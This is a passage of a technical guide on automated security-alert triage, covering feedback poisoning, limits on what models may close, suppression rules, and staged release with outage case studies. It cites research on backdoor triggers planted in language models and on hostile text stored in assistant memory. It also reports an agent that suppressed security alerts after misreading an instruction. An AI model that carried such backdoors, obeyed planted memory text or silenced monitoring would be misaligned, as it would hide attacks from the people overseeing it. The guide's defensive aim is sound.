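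Suppose the software automatically closes an alert if analysts escalated fewer than 5% of similar alerts in the past month. One rare type appeared four times, and analysts escalated it once, a rate of 25%. An intruder then triggers the same alert 17 times with harmless activity, and the analysts close all 17. The rate falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, so the software closes the next alert of that type without showing it to anyone, even if it comes from a real attack.

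If analysts escalated e of n alerts and the threshold is t, the rate falls below the threshold when the number of extra closures exceeds:

e / t − n

For the rare type, that is 1 / 0.05 − 4 = 16. For a type that appeared 400 times with 100 escalations, it is 1,600. The organisation's total number of alerts does not appear in the formula, so 17 closures would silence the rare type even in a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day. Every one of those closures was also correct, so an audit for analysts' mistakes would find nothing wrong.

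Real systems are more complicated. Sophos's AACT, for example, uses history from several periods and from other customers, so no single ratio determines the outcome. Sharing history makes it harder for activity at one company to skew the combined data, but if that activity does skew it, the other customers can be affected too.

### Evidence that small or repeated patterns matter

The example above is an inference from how such systems learn and does not describe a known attack. Experiments and real use support some parts of it.

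Wrong labels from analysts caused AACT's only two complete losses of events. The mistakes were apparently ordinary, but the software would have learned the same thing if an attacker had arranged those labels.

Canale measured what happens when harmless activity repeatedly triggers a detection rule. His system gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often. In the version he recommends, the weight is:

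signal's score / (1 + f / 10)

Here f is the number of times the rule fires per day, so ten firings a day halve the weight. One rule detects programs that have never run in the company before. When employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system's detection rate for attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. No attacker caused this, and an attacker who installed 300 new programs a day would be conspicuous. But if a rule normally fires twice a day, an intruder could cut its weight by more than a third by triggering it eight more times that day.

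General language models can also learn harmful behaviour from few examples. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to give each model a hidden trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them close a particular type of alert. But the finding undermines the assumption that a large amount of clean data will dilute a few planted examples. Triage models may also train on much less data. Canale's small model learned from 1,208 alerts, so a dozen wrong labels would be about 1% of the total.

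An attacker can poison an agent through its stored memory, without any training. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) reports that hostile text stored in the memory of assistants built on models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could lie dormant for several sessions before causing unauthorised actions. The tests covered general assistants rather than triage agents. A triage agent that stores notes on past cases would seem to have the same weakness, because a note influenced by hostile text could affect how the agent handles later cases that contain no such text.

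An intruder's cover story could also spread through the closure reasons that Elastic's security team tells its agents to trust for 30 days. If the story convinces one analyst, the agent may recommend closing the next alert for the same reason. The second analyst then has both the agent's advice and a colleague's earlier decision in favour of closure, and if they agree, the 30 days start again.

### Slow changes and shifting baselines

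Some systems do not need labels. They learn what is normal for each user or machine and raise an alert when activity departs from it, so an attacker who changes behaviour slowly enough can cause the system to learn malicious activity as normal.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when a laptop sends more than twice its average daily volume over the previous 30 days. If the volume grows by 5% a day, it will be almost 19 times the original after 60 days. The rule will never fire, because the average rises too and each day's volume stays below twice that average. A second rule that compared each day with a fixed average from before the growth began would fire on day 15.

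Under the fixed average, a laptop whose owner moves to a job with larger files will keep raising alerts until someone updates the baseline, and that update is another chance to accept an attack as normal. If an intruder was already active when the baseline data was collected, both rules will treat the intrusion as ordinary behaviour.

### Protecting the feedback

Teams can limit how much a closure influences later decisions. The defences below follow from the mechanisms above, and only the first comes from a published account of a working triage system.

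| Defence | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on analysts' verdicts, as Sophos does | The software's own closures cannot justify more closures | Analysts' mistakes, and correct closures of alerts that an attacker staged |
| Count repeated closures from one machine or account once | In the earlier example, an attacker would need 17 sources instead of one | Attackers who control many machines or accounts |
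| Require a second analyst to approve a reason before agents reuse it | One mistaken analyst cannot mislead the agents | Excuses that convince both analysts |
| Record which closures each model version and verdict used | The team can remove bad examples and find the verdicts they affected | Bad examples that nobody has identified |

Counting repeated alerts from the same source only once would also discard useful information. Three hundred laptops that run the same backup software would still count as 300 sources, but a server that causes the same false alarm every hour would count as a single example. Analysts would have to close that server's alerts for longer before the software learned to close them itself. The extra work would be easiest to justify for rare types of alert, where a few closures can change the outcome.

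## Limits on what an automated decision may close

A policy limit is a fixed rule, applied outside the model, on what the model may close. It restricts how many alerts a wrong verdict, suppression rule or model version can hide before a person sees one of them, but it does not make verdicts more accurate.

### Why the limit must sit outside the model

The easiest way to restrict a model is to put the restriction in its instructions, as Tsegai and colleagues did in AIDA. They warn its final agent that an alert it labels a false positive may go unreviewed. The agent may base that label on positive evidence of a harmless cause, or on the absence of attacker tools, reconnaissance and unusual behaviour in the alert's own contents. A search that finds no related threats is not enough by itself.

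This standard is sensible, but the agent decides whether the evidence meets it, so a cover story that convinces the agent also satisfies the standard.

Ordinary code between the model and the alert queue avoids this weakness. If it rejects every attempt to close an alert about the server that checks employees' passwords, those alerts stay open whatever the attacker wrote, and the restriction still applies after the team changes models. The code is also easy to test because it always treats the same input the same way. In one of Canale's tests, Gemini 4 was given the same input twice at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and it kept an attack's only alert open the first time but closed it the second.

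The code's inputs should also come from outside the model where possible. For example, a minimum confidence score is useless if the model always outputs 0.9, as Canale's small trained models did. He suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on alerts not used in training, but he has not tested this.

### Alert classes that always reach a person

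The simplest limit is a list of detection rules whose alerts go straight to an analyst. Canale's list covers rare, severe signs such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment or reading stored passwords. In one two-day simulation, 39 alerts went to analysts this way.

The list does not help with an attack that raises no listed alert. It can also fail if a listed rule becomes noisy, because analysts may start to skim its alerts. In Canale's tests, adding the list to his other limits raised the share of attacks that analysts could see by at most 1.9 percentage points.

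### A ceiling on the risk score

A second limit checks how much suspicious activity has built up around a user, machine or service. Canale's system keeps a risk score r for each of them. A new signal with weight w changes the score to:

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The score halves every six hours. The system can raise an alert once the score reaches 0.7, and the alert goes to an analyst if the score is 0.9 or above, regardless of the model's verdict.

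Three signals of weight 0.6 within a few minutes raise the score to 0.6, then 0.84, then 0.94, which is above the ceiling. If they arrive six hours apart, the score reaches only 0.6, 0.72 and 0.74, and more signals at that pace never raise it past 0.75. A patient attacker can therefore trigger alerts that the model is still allowed to close. A longer half-life would help, but it would also let harmless activity build up in the score. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

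A risk score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of attack. The risk scores in Canale's first triage test had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 50%. His complete system, which also passes risk between related users and machines, had a better Brier score of 0.10.

### Canale's tests of a gate and a complete pipeline

Canale first added a gate to the simulation in which Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had lost 17 of 39 detected attacks. The model could now close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. The gate kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model had wrongly closed, and it recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks. False positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

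The extra reviews are worthwhile in the simulation, where the gate recovered about four attacks a day. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and the number of extra false positives stayed the same, each recovered attack would require about 1,150 extra reviews, or $23,000 at $20 each. This would still be worthwhile if a lost attack cost $1 million. However, the gate did not recover 11 of the 39 lost attacks, because the model had closed their alerts with high confidence and their risk scores were below the ceiling.

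The complete pipeline combined the list of severe alerts, the better risk scores and the gate. It checked the risk ceiling before calling the model, so high-risk alerts never waited for its verdict. This order cut model calls by 19% without changing any outcomes.

Over three two-day simulations, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model said, and the other 25 depended on its verdicts. Canale tried several models in that position:

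| Model at the end of the pipeline | Lost, of the 25 attacks | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, one pass | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, two passes | 0 | 10.2 |

The limits matter most when the model is bad. A model that confidently closed everything it was allowed to close would have lost 25 of the 127 detected attacks, about 20%, whereas without limits it could have lost them all.

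Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the pipeline also raises alerts about related users and machines. When Canale removed the gate and the list of severe alerts, Gemini 4 missed four attacks, and there were 2.5 fewer false positives a day. The risk scoring made a larger difference. In one simulation with 3.3 false positives a day, Gemini 4 left 37% of all attacks visible with the simpler scores and 67% with the better ones.

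Zero losses in 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. In three new simulations, created after Canale had finalized the design, Gemini 4 did lose four of 128 detected attacks. Two of the four were attack types he had held out when tuning the detection rules.

Limits on closing alerts also cannot help when an attack raises no alert. In the first three simulations, the pipeline detected 88% of attacks whose types were used for tuning, but only 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) whose types were held out.

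### Scope by system, account and detection rule

A scope limit checks whether an alert comes from the systems, accounts and detection rule named in a suppression rule. If any of these differ, the alert stays open. Microsoft's guide to false positives in Sentinel, its SIEM, describes how an analyst can create an exception from a single incident, with suggested conditions taken from that incident. The analyst can then add more detection rules or widen one network address to a range. One example in the guide excludes a range of 32,768 addresses.

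Scope can also fail because the condition doesn't do what its author intended. One version of the guide offers a filter meant to remove events only when both the address and the user match those listed. It actually removes events that match either one, because it keeps an event only if both differ.

Suppose that each day the user signs in ten times from that address and five times from elsewhere, and other people sign in from the address 200 times. The intended exception would cover 10 sign-ins a day, but the filter covers 215. Someone who stole the user's password could sign in from anywhere without triggering the rule.

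### Expiry dates

A suppression rule with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, and matching alerts then return to the queue. Sentinel's closing rules expire after 24 hours by default, which suits maintenance work. An expiry date is optional in Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, according to a Microsoft guide. WithSecure's warnings about old rules are a weaker safeguard than expiry, because an old rule keeps closing alerts until someone acts.

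An expiry date no longer limits a suppression rule once renewal is automatic. *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021), a post on a Microsoft blog, presents a method for extending many rules at once. This saves work when somebody has checked the rules, but if the method runs on a schedule without a check, it makes every rule permanent even though each still shows an expiry date.

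### Caps on closures per rule and hour

A volume cap limits how many alerts the software can close under each detection rule in an hour. Once the software reaches the cap, it leaves further alerts under that rule open and notifies the rule's owner. Canale did not test a cap, so the argument for one is based on arithmetic.

The faulty rule in the earlier example closes 2,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of them from attacks, so by the exposure formula it closes an average of six attack alerts in 30 days. The rule closes about 83 alerts an hour, so a cap of 50 that resets every hour would still allow 1,200 closures a day, or an average of 3.6 attack alerts in 30 days. If the cap instead stopped the rule after 50 closures until a person had found the fault, the rule would close an average of 0.005 attack alerts. A cap should therefore stay triggered until someone investigates.

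Caps work against sudden, large errors, but they miss a rare attack that triggers a rule that raises few alerts. Suppose a detection rule raises four alerts a month and an intruder triggers it twice, two hours apart. Even a cap of one closure an hour would let the software close both alerts. Only a cap of zero would work, which amounts to putting the rule on the list of those whose alerts always go to a person.

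This is often manageable because rules that rarely fire create little work. A hundred rules with four alerts a month each would add about 13 alerts a day. Canale suggests a related limit, also untested, that would stop a trained model from closing alerts whose signals never appeared in its training data.

### Approval and restricted rights

Some rules are broad enough that a second person should approve them. The software can recognise many of these by fixed signs, such as a condition that covers several detection rules, a range of addresses or a whole folder, or the lack of an expiry date. It keeps such a rule inactive, and the alerts continue, until the second person approves it.

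Approval by a second person fails if that person reads only the rule's description. Someone who compared the Sentinel filter with its explanation could easily have missed the mistake, but testing the filter on an event with the right user and the wrong address would have exposed it. Defender for Cloud can simulate how many past alerts a new rule would have suppressed, but this mainly predicts workload, as does Google's similar test. Someone can also avoid approval by splitting one broad rule into many narrow ones, so the software should check their combined reach. Staged release, in which a rule first applies to only some alerts, limits the effect of mistakes that both people miss.

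Restricted rights prevent most people and programs from creating suppression rules. According to Microsoft, only accounts with the Security admin or Owner role can create or delete these rules in Defender for Cloud, while Reader roles can view them. The restriction is incomplete if people can suppress alerts another way. Sentinel, for example, can read exceptions from a shared list, which analysts can extend without editing any detection rule. One list can feed several rules, so permission to edit it may matter more than permission to edit a single rule.

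An intruder who steals an administrator's account can use its rights to suppress alerts. Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a detection rule that raises an alert when someone creates or changes a suppression rule in Microsoft's cloud. Elastic rates this alert as low severity, so a team that ignores low-severity alerts would miss it. It belongs on the list of alerts that always go to a person.

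A model that closes alerts should not be able to change its own limits. The Straits Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts after interpreting an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to those alerts. Software can still propose changes. In version 9.5 of Elastic's product, an agent can draft a new detection rule, but an analyst has to approve it before the software creates it.

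### The backup exclusion with each limit

In the earlier example, a company excluded its backup program by filename, and an intruder later used the same filename to copy files from 12 laptops without triggering an alert. Suppose the analyst added the exclusion on 1 March, the company removed the software on 15 January of the following year, and the theft took place on 1 June of that year. The exclusion would have been in force for 457 days, and the same theft would have gone undetected on any of those days.

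| Limit | Theft alerts left open on 1 June | Days on which the theft would have gone unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 457 |
| Exact program location and backup account | 12 of 12 | 0, or 457 if the intruder has administrator rights |
| Expiry after 90 days, renewed while the software is in use | 12 of 12 | 360 |
| Fixed cap of 310 closures an hour | 0 of 12 | 457 |
| Cap 10% above the average for that hour over the past 30 days | 12 of 12 | 350 |

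Narrowing the exclusion's scope helps most because it also protects the company while the backup software is in use. If one intruder in four gained administrator rights, a narrow scope would reduce the expected exposure by 75%. Expiry reduces the total by only 21%, but it cuts the time the exclusion stays in place after the software is no longer used from 137 days to 40. Together they would reduce the expected exposure by about 80%.

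Both caps require the company to replace the exclusion with a rule that closes alerts after the system raises them, because an exclusion leaves no alerts to count. If all 300 laptops back up within the same hour, a fixed cap has to allow at least 300 closures, so the rule could close all 12 theft alerts at another time of day. If the theft coincided with the backups, the software would leave two of the 312 alerts open, but both might be ordinary backup alerts. The cap based on recent volume works in June because the backups stopped months earlier and the cap has since fallen to zero.

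### When a limit triggers or the model fails

When a limit blocks a closure, the alert should stay open, with a note recording the model's verdict and the limit that blocked it. An alert should also stay open when the model is unavailable, takes too long or gives an unusable answer. Such failures can be common. Before training, Canale's small model failed to finish its answer on 62% of alerts when he restricted it to 320 tokens (short pieces of text). Software that treated a missing answer as permission to close would have closed most of the queue.

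Leaving every alert open can give analysts more work than they can finish. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. At those rates, if a model that normally closes 90 alerts a day closed none, the analysts' daily work would rise from 7.5 hours to 75.

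A flood of alerts can also create blind spots. Forty percent of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. A team therefore needs to decide in advance which alerts analysts will read first during an outage. Alerts that always require a person should come first, then those with the highest risk scores, while the rest stay open until the model is working again.

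Sorting cases by risk score can help a team find more attacks when it can't open every case. Canale simulated a team that opened only ten case files a day, each containing a day's alerts about one user, machine or service. With his better risk scores, the team found 46% of the attacks, compared with 25% with ordinary tuned rules. The simulated company had about 35 attacks a day, so ranking would probably be harder where attacks are rare.

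### Should a person review every closure?

Security companies disagree about whether software should close alerts before anyone has read them. Splunk's *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?* advises against relying on AI alone to do this, because human experience and intuition can catch what a model would dismiss. Its author's former team found an intruder's hidden program on a server after noticing that more data was leaving the server than entering it, which a model might have treated as an ordinary spike.

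Splunk also argues that generative AI invents too much to handle critical tasks. Canale's results weaken this argument, since neither Gemini model cited a log record that did not exist. The models instead misjudged real records, so a reviewer would have to check the records as well as the model's summary.

Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, describes a gradual alternative in which teams begin by approving every closure and later let the software close well-understood types of alert while analysts supervise. Elastic similarly advises starting with only notes and tags.

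Security teams also differ in how they review automated verdicts. About 100 of Kohgadai's respondents (40%) already use AI in their SOC. Of these, 57% said a person reviews every verdict before closure, and 40% said senior analysts check a sample; respondents could report more than one method. None gave the software full autonomy without supervision.

Much of the disagreement depends on alert volume. If checking a verdict takes five minutes, checking 100 alerts a day takes a little over eight hours, about one analyst's working day. Checking 500 takes almost 42 hours, and 27% of the organisations in the survey receive at least that many a day. If a person had to review every alert, many of these organisations would leave some unread or approve verdicts hurriedly.

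Good assistance can reduce the time that review takes. In a Cloud Security Alliance study of two types of escalated alert, analysts with AI help finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those working manually. But the study covered only alerts that already seemed to need investigation. An analyst who approves the closure of hundreds of harmless alerts a day may pay less attention to each.

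In Canale's simulation of the response to attacks, the company contained 32 attacks when a person reviewed every alert, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When the model could close alerts and isolate machines by itself, the company contained only 17, although the median delay fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell to six a day. The comparison probably favours human review, because the simulation delayed the reviewers but does not appear to have made them misjudge alerts. The simulation also gave the model much more freedom than supporters of bounded automation propose.

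The choice can differ between detection rules. If a rule fires four times a month and each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 20 minutes a month, and a volume cap offers no protection there. For a rule that fires thousands of times a day, full review is impractical, but there is enough history to judge whether the model's closures are safe.

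## Testing and releasing a change to the triage system

Policy limits reduce the harm a bad threshold, rule or model can do once it is in use. Testing and gradual release can stop a bad change before it affects every alert. To get that protection, a team has to treat each new threshold, suppression rule, prompt, stored instruction and model version as a software release, even if the change is one number on a settings page.

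Companies that release their programs carefully don't always do the same for settings and data. Large outages at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the network company Cloudflare in 2025 both began when a faulty file reached machines around the world at once. Both companies would have released a new version of the program itself in stages.

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and its current triage model sends 200 of them to analysts. A new model would close 60 of those 200 and send analysts 10 others that the current model closes. The team could take the new model through these steps:

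| Step | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Both versions triage alerts from past attacks | The new version loses no attack that the current one keeps visible |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Both versions triage types of attack that nobody used in tuning | The new version loses no more attacks than the current one, and no type disappears completely |
| Shadow running | The new version judges live alerts, but only the current version's decisions take effect | Analysts find no attack among 1,500 alerts that only the new version would close |
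| Small group | The new version's decisions apply to 5% of machines for two weeks | Every seeded attack reaches a person, and the software returns a usable verdict on every alert |
| Comparison | The team compares these machines with similar ones on the current version | Closures under each detection rule match the shadow run, and analysts find no attack among the extra closures |
| Wider release | The new version takes over 25%, 50% and then all machines, with a week's wait each time | The two previous conditions still hold |
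| Rollback, ready throughout | Software restores the previous version if a condition fails | The team has rehearsed it before the small-group step |

These figures are examples, and each team would set its own based on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed threat could do. The team also needs a saved copy of everything that affects a verdict, including the instructions, thresholds, suppression rules and stored feedback from analysts, so that it can reproduce the current version for comparison or return to it.

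### Replay against past attacks

The replay compares the two versions attack by attack, because the total stays the same if the new version catches two more attacks but loses two that the old one caught. It should count lost attacks as well as closed alerts, as Canale does. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the team should run each attack several times and count it as lost if any run loses it.

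A good replay requires the software to find the evidence itself. Tsegai and colleagues contrast their test, ALERT-BENCH, with an earlier one that gives the system a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. In ALERT-BENCH, the system starts with only the alert and has to search recorded logs in a working SIEM. A replay that supplies the evidence can't reveal that a model fails to look for it. The replay also has to hide notes and closures that analysts wrote after the alert, or the model may copy their conclusions.

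### What zero misses establishes

A new version that passes every replay may still have a high miss rate. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
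| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Few organisations have 300 past attacks to replay. In just over four years, the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had seven successful attacks that its network alerts could reveal. A new version that kept all seven visible could still miss up to 35% of similar attacks. Counting each alert from these attacks as a separate test would not help much, because alerts from the same attack are not independent.

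The labels can also favour the system the team wants to replace. Suppose 50 past alerts came from attacks, but the current version wrongly closed ten of them and nobody noticed. The records then label 40 alerts as attacks and the other ten as harmless. Version A, which repeats the current version's mistakes, would score better against these labels than version B, which catches the ten hidden attacks but misses one of the 40.

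| | Miss rate in replay | Extra "false alarms" in replay | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0% | 0 | 20% |
| Version B | 2.5% | 10 | 2% |

Version A scores better in the replay, although it misses ten times as many attack alerts. More replays with the same labels would only repeat the error. The team needs some labels from other sources, such as attacks that outsiders reported, seeded attacks, or a random sample of closures that analysts have checked.

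### REFINE's test for new instructions

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that rewrites its own triage instructions and has a built-in release test. A language model drafts the instructions from 100 past alerts and revises them after seeing its errors on five alerts at a time. The system then scores promising versions on all 100 and accepts only those that escalate every high-risk alert (100% recall). It picks the most accurate of these. If none pass, people continue to triage the alerts.

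One run shows why changes need testing on the full set of alerts. An edit raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but also made the model close two of the eight high-risk alerts. After each of two later edits, the model triaged all five alerts in that edit's batch correctly, but only 21% to 22% of the full set.

Chen and colleagues tested the accepted instructions on 600 later alerts from a large company's SOC, 150 for each of four alert types. The system used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and the results are averages over three runs. The share of harmless alerts closed can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

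| Type of alert | High-risk alerts in later test | Missed | Upper bound if none missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 0% | 4.4% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 19% | – | 76% |
| Access to stored credentials | 19 | 0% | 15% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 45% | 98% |

The second row shows that instructions can pass a replay test and still miss many later alerts. The accepted instructions missed none of the 40 high-risk alerts about suspicious programs in the original set, but they missed about 12 of 60 later ones. That is about 20%, far above the 7.5% that 3/n would give. The same model without any learned instructions missed 23% of the later alerts, so the accepted instructions helped only slightly. Instructions produced by ACE, a competing method, also passed the test but missed about 42% of the later alerts.

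The 3/n bound does not apply here because the system kept revising its instructions until one version had no misses. Suppose a team tries eight versions on the same eight high-risk alerts, and each version truly misses 20% of such alerts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version catches all eight is 77%. To use the bound, a team has to test its chosen version on attacks it did not use to make the choice.

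The alerts about stored credentials also changed, but the result was safer. Using the instructions, the model closed about 90% of the harmless alerts in the original set but only 47% later, mostly because the company had installed security tools and applications that the instructions did not cover. The model sent those alerts to analysts, which took up their time but missed nothing.

The labels in both sets are the analysts' everyday decisions, so REFINE can learn their mistakes. Chen and colleagues also did not test attackers who deliberately exploit its blind spots. When a check finds a missed threat or accuracy drops, REFINE builds a new set from recent alerts. Chen and colleagues argue that old examples can mislead, for instance when the company has since blocked the address behind an attack. But REFINE is then no longer tested on types of attack that haven't occurred recently. A team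 could also keep a permanent set of past attacks, and remove one only when somebody can explain why it no longer matters.

### Attacks that played no part in tuning

Replay covers only attacks that the organisation has seen and recognised. Good results on those may not carry over to other attacks, and they did not for Canale's reinforcement-trained models. The second step therefore needs types of attack that nobody used to write instructions, train the model or set thresholds. Someone outside the tuning team should keep them. Once the team fixes a failure on one type, that type is part of tuning, and the next release needs a different one.

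Like seeded attacks, this step is better at exposing large blind spots than at measuring miss rates. A version that wrongly closes half the attacks of one type has only a 0.1% chance of catching all ten in a test, but a version that catches all ten could still miss 26% of attacks of that type.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version records a verdict on each live alert while the current version still controls how the alert is handled. In the example, the new version would close 60 alerts a day that analysts now read. Analysts will review those alerts anyway, so comparing their decisions with the new version's verdicts takes almost no extra work. The comparison is reliable only if they can't see the new version's verdict while they decide.

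After 25 days they will have reviewed 1,500 such alerts. If none came from an attack, the upper bound on the share of attacks among alerts of this kind is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. That matches the earlier limit for closing an alert unread when a miss costs $10,000 on average. If a miss costs $1 million, the 150,000 reviews calculated earlier would take almost seven years.

The 0.2% is a share of closures, and it reveals little about the miss rate. If only 0.01% of the 1,500 alerts came from attacks, the team would expect 0.15 attack alerts, so a clean result probably means there was nothing to miss. Shadow running is more useful for finding faults that a replay would hide, such as a broken link to the staff directory. The team should also read the ten alerts a day that only the new version would escalate, because some may be attacks that the current version has been closing.

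At no stage do analysts see the alerts that both versions would close. If both models miss the same kind of threat, the shadow run will only show that they agree on those alerts.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company updates the software's detection patterns 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the software to its own machines first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The company did not release updates to the detection patterns in stages.

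CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new kind of pattern that had 21 input fields, for which the program supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every pattern, including those used in testing, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July the company released a pattern that required a particular value in field 21. The automatic checker approved the file because it was written to expect 21 values. The program then tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

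CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes this count to Microsoft. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. On 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

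The company was confident partly because four earlier patterns of this kind had worked. Even if those releases had been independent tests, four successes would only rule out failure rates above 53%. The evidence was weaker still because none of the four used the faulty field. A replay can also leave a change untested. If a new exclusion depends on a network address and the replayed alerts contain no addresses, the exclusion will pass without ever taking effect. The team should check that its tests exercise the part that changed.

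CrowdStrike added tests with specific values in every field and made the program check the length of the list before reading it. Pattern files now go to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait at each stage. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says customers can choose separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or keep a particular version of the patterns. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor them.

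### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model read a list of about 60 features from a file that the company rebuilt every five minutes and sent to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query that generated this file return duplicate rows, and the file grew beyond the software's limit of 200 features (Cloudflare, 2025).

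Cloudflare was running two generations of its traffic software. The newer one crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors. In alert triage, a score of zero might mean that the software found no sign of an attack, and the same fault could then close every alert without producing an error.

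The company had introduced the database change gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, but each file then went to the whole network. Changing a data source gradually therefore does not protect a triage system that applies the result to every alert at once. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find, because good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, about three hours after the failures began.

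On 5 December, a second settings change that went everywhere at once caused another outage, which affected 28% of the applications that use Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare (2026) reports that most internal settings changes now spread gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps the old one, and if no old file is available, it lets traffic through. The equivalent for triage is to leave alerts open. Release tools can also fail. A change that Cloudflare made as part of this safety programme caused an outage in February 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

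### Why a small group reveals crashes better than missed attacks

If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company would have known within minutes. Such a fault crashes ordinary machines in normal use, and the company can detect it because they stop responding.

A wrongful closure can happen only when there is an attack. Suppose a company detects 12 attacks a year, spread evenly over its machines. A group of 5% of machines can expect 12 × 0.05 × 2/52, or about 0.02, attacks in two weeks. The group would need five years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the new version misses a tenth of attacks, the group would need about 50 years to have the same chance of a miss, and the miss would not trigger an alarm.

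Two Microsoft incidents were less immediate than a crash on release but more visible than a silent miss. In one, in October 2025, bad configuration data passed every health check in a staged release of Azure Front Door, a service that routes web traffic, and caused a crash only after spreading worldwide. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, trace the crash to a delayed clean-up task. Microsoft then made configuration processing immediate and lengthened the waits between release stages.

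The other fault, in September 2024, stopped some security logs from reaching Microsoft's systems. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the company detected the problem after three days and needed two more weeks for a partial workaround. Some records were permanently lost. Microsoft said it had followed its safe deployment practices, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, a less direct source. Missing logs reduce the volume of data, which software can measure. It would be harder to detect a model that starts to close one rare type of alert, with four examples among 30,000 a month, because the figures on a dashboard would barely change.

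The team therefore has to create its own evidence during the small-group step. It can seed attacks and check whether the new version misses them. It can also keep the old version running in the background and have analysts read every alert that only the new version closes, which is about three alerts a day with 5% of machines.

If the team randomly assigns 5% of individual alerts to the new version, the old version will almost certainly judge some of the alerts from any attack that produces several, so the attack will probably stay visible. But the team then can't see whether the new version would miss the whole attack. Dividing the alerts by machine tests this better but is riskier, though the background copy of the old version offsets some of that risk.

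Delaying a change is risky when attackers are already using a new method. Changes to customer settings in Azure Front Door used to spread in five to ten minutes, but took about 45 minutes after the outage. If a change only sends more alerts to analysts, a triage team may need only a brief check for crashes and an overloaded queue before releasing it. A change that closes more alerts can usually wait, because the delay only takes up analysts' time.

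### Automatic rollback

Software can restore the old version as soon as a seeded attack fails to reach a person, verdicts go missing, or closures under a detection rule exceed the shadow run's prediction by a set margin. It should not wait for somebody to find the cause. At Cloudflare, engineers spent more than two hours on other explanations before they began restoring an earlier file, which ended most of the outage.

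The saved copy needs protection too. In the Azure incident, the release appeared successful, so the system overwrote its "last known good" copy with the faulty data. A triage team should keep several older versions and mark a new one as good only after the full waiting period. If an outside company hosts the model, the team needs to know how long that company will keep the old version available.

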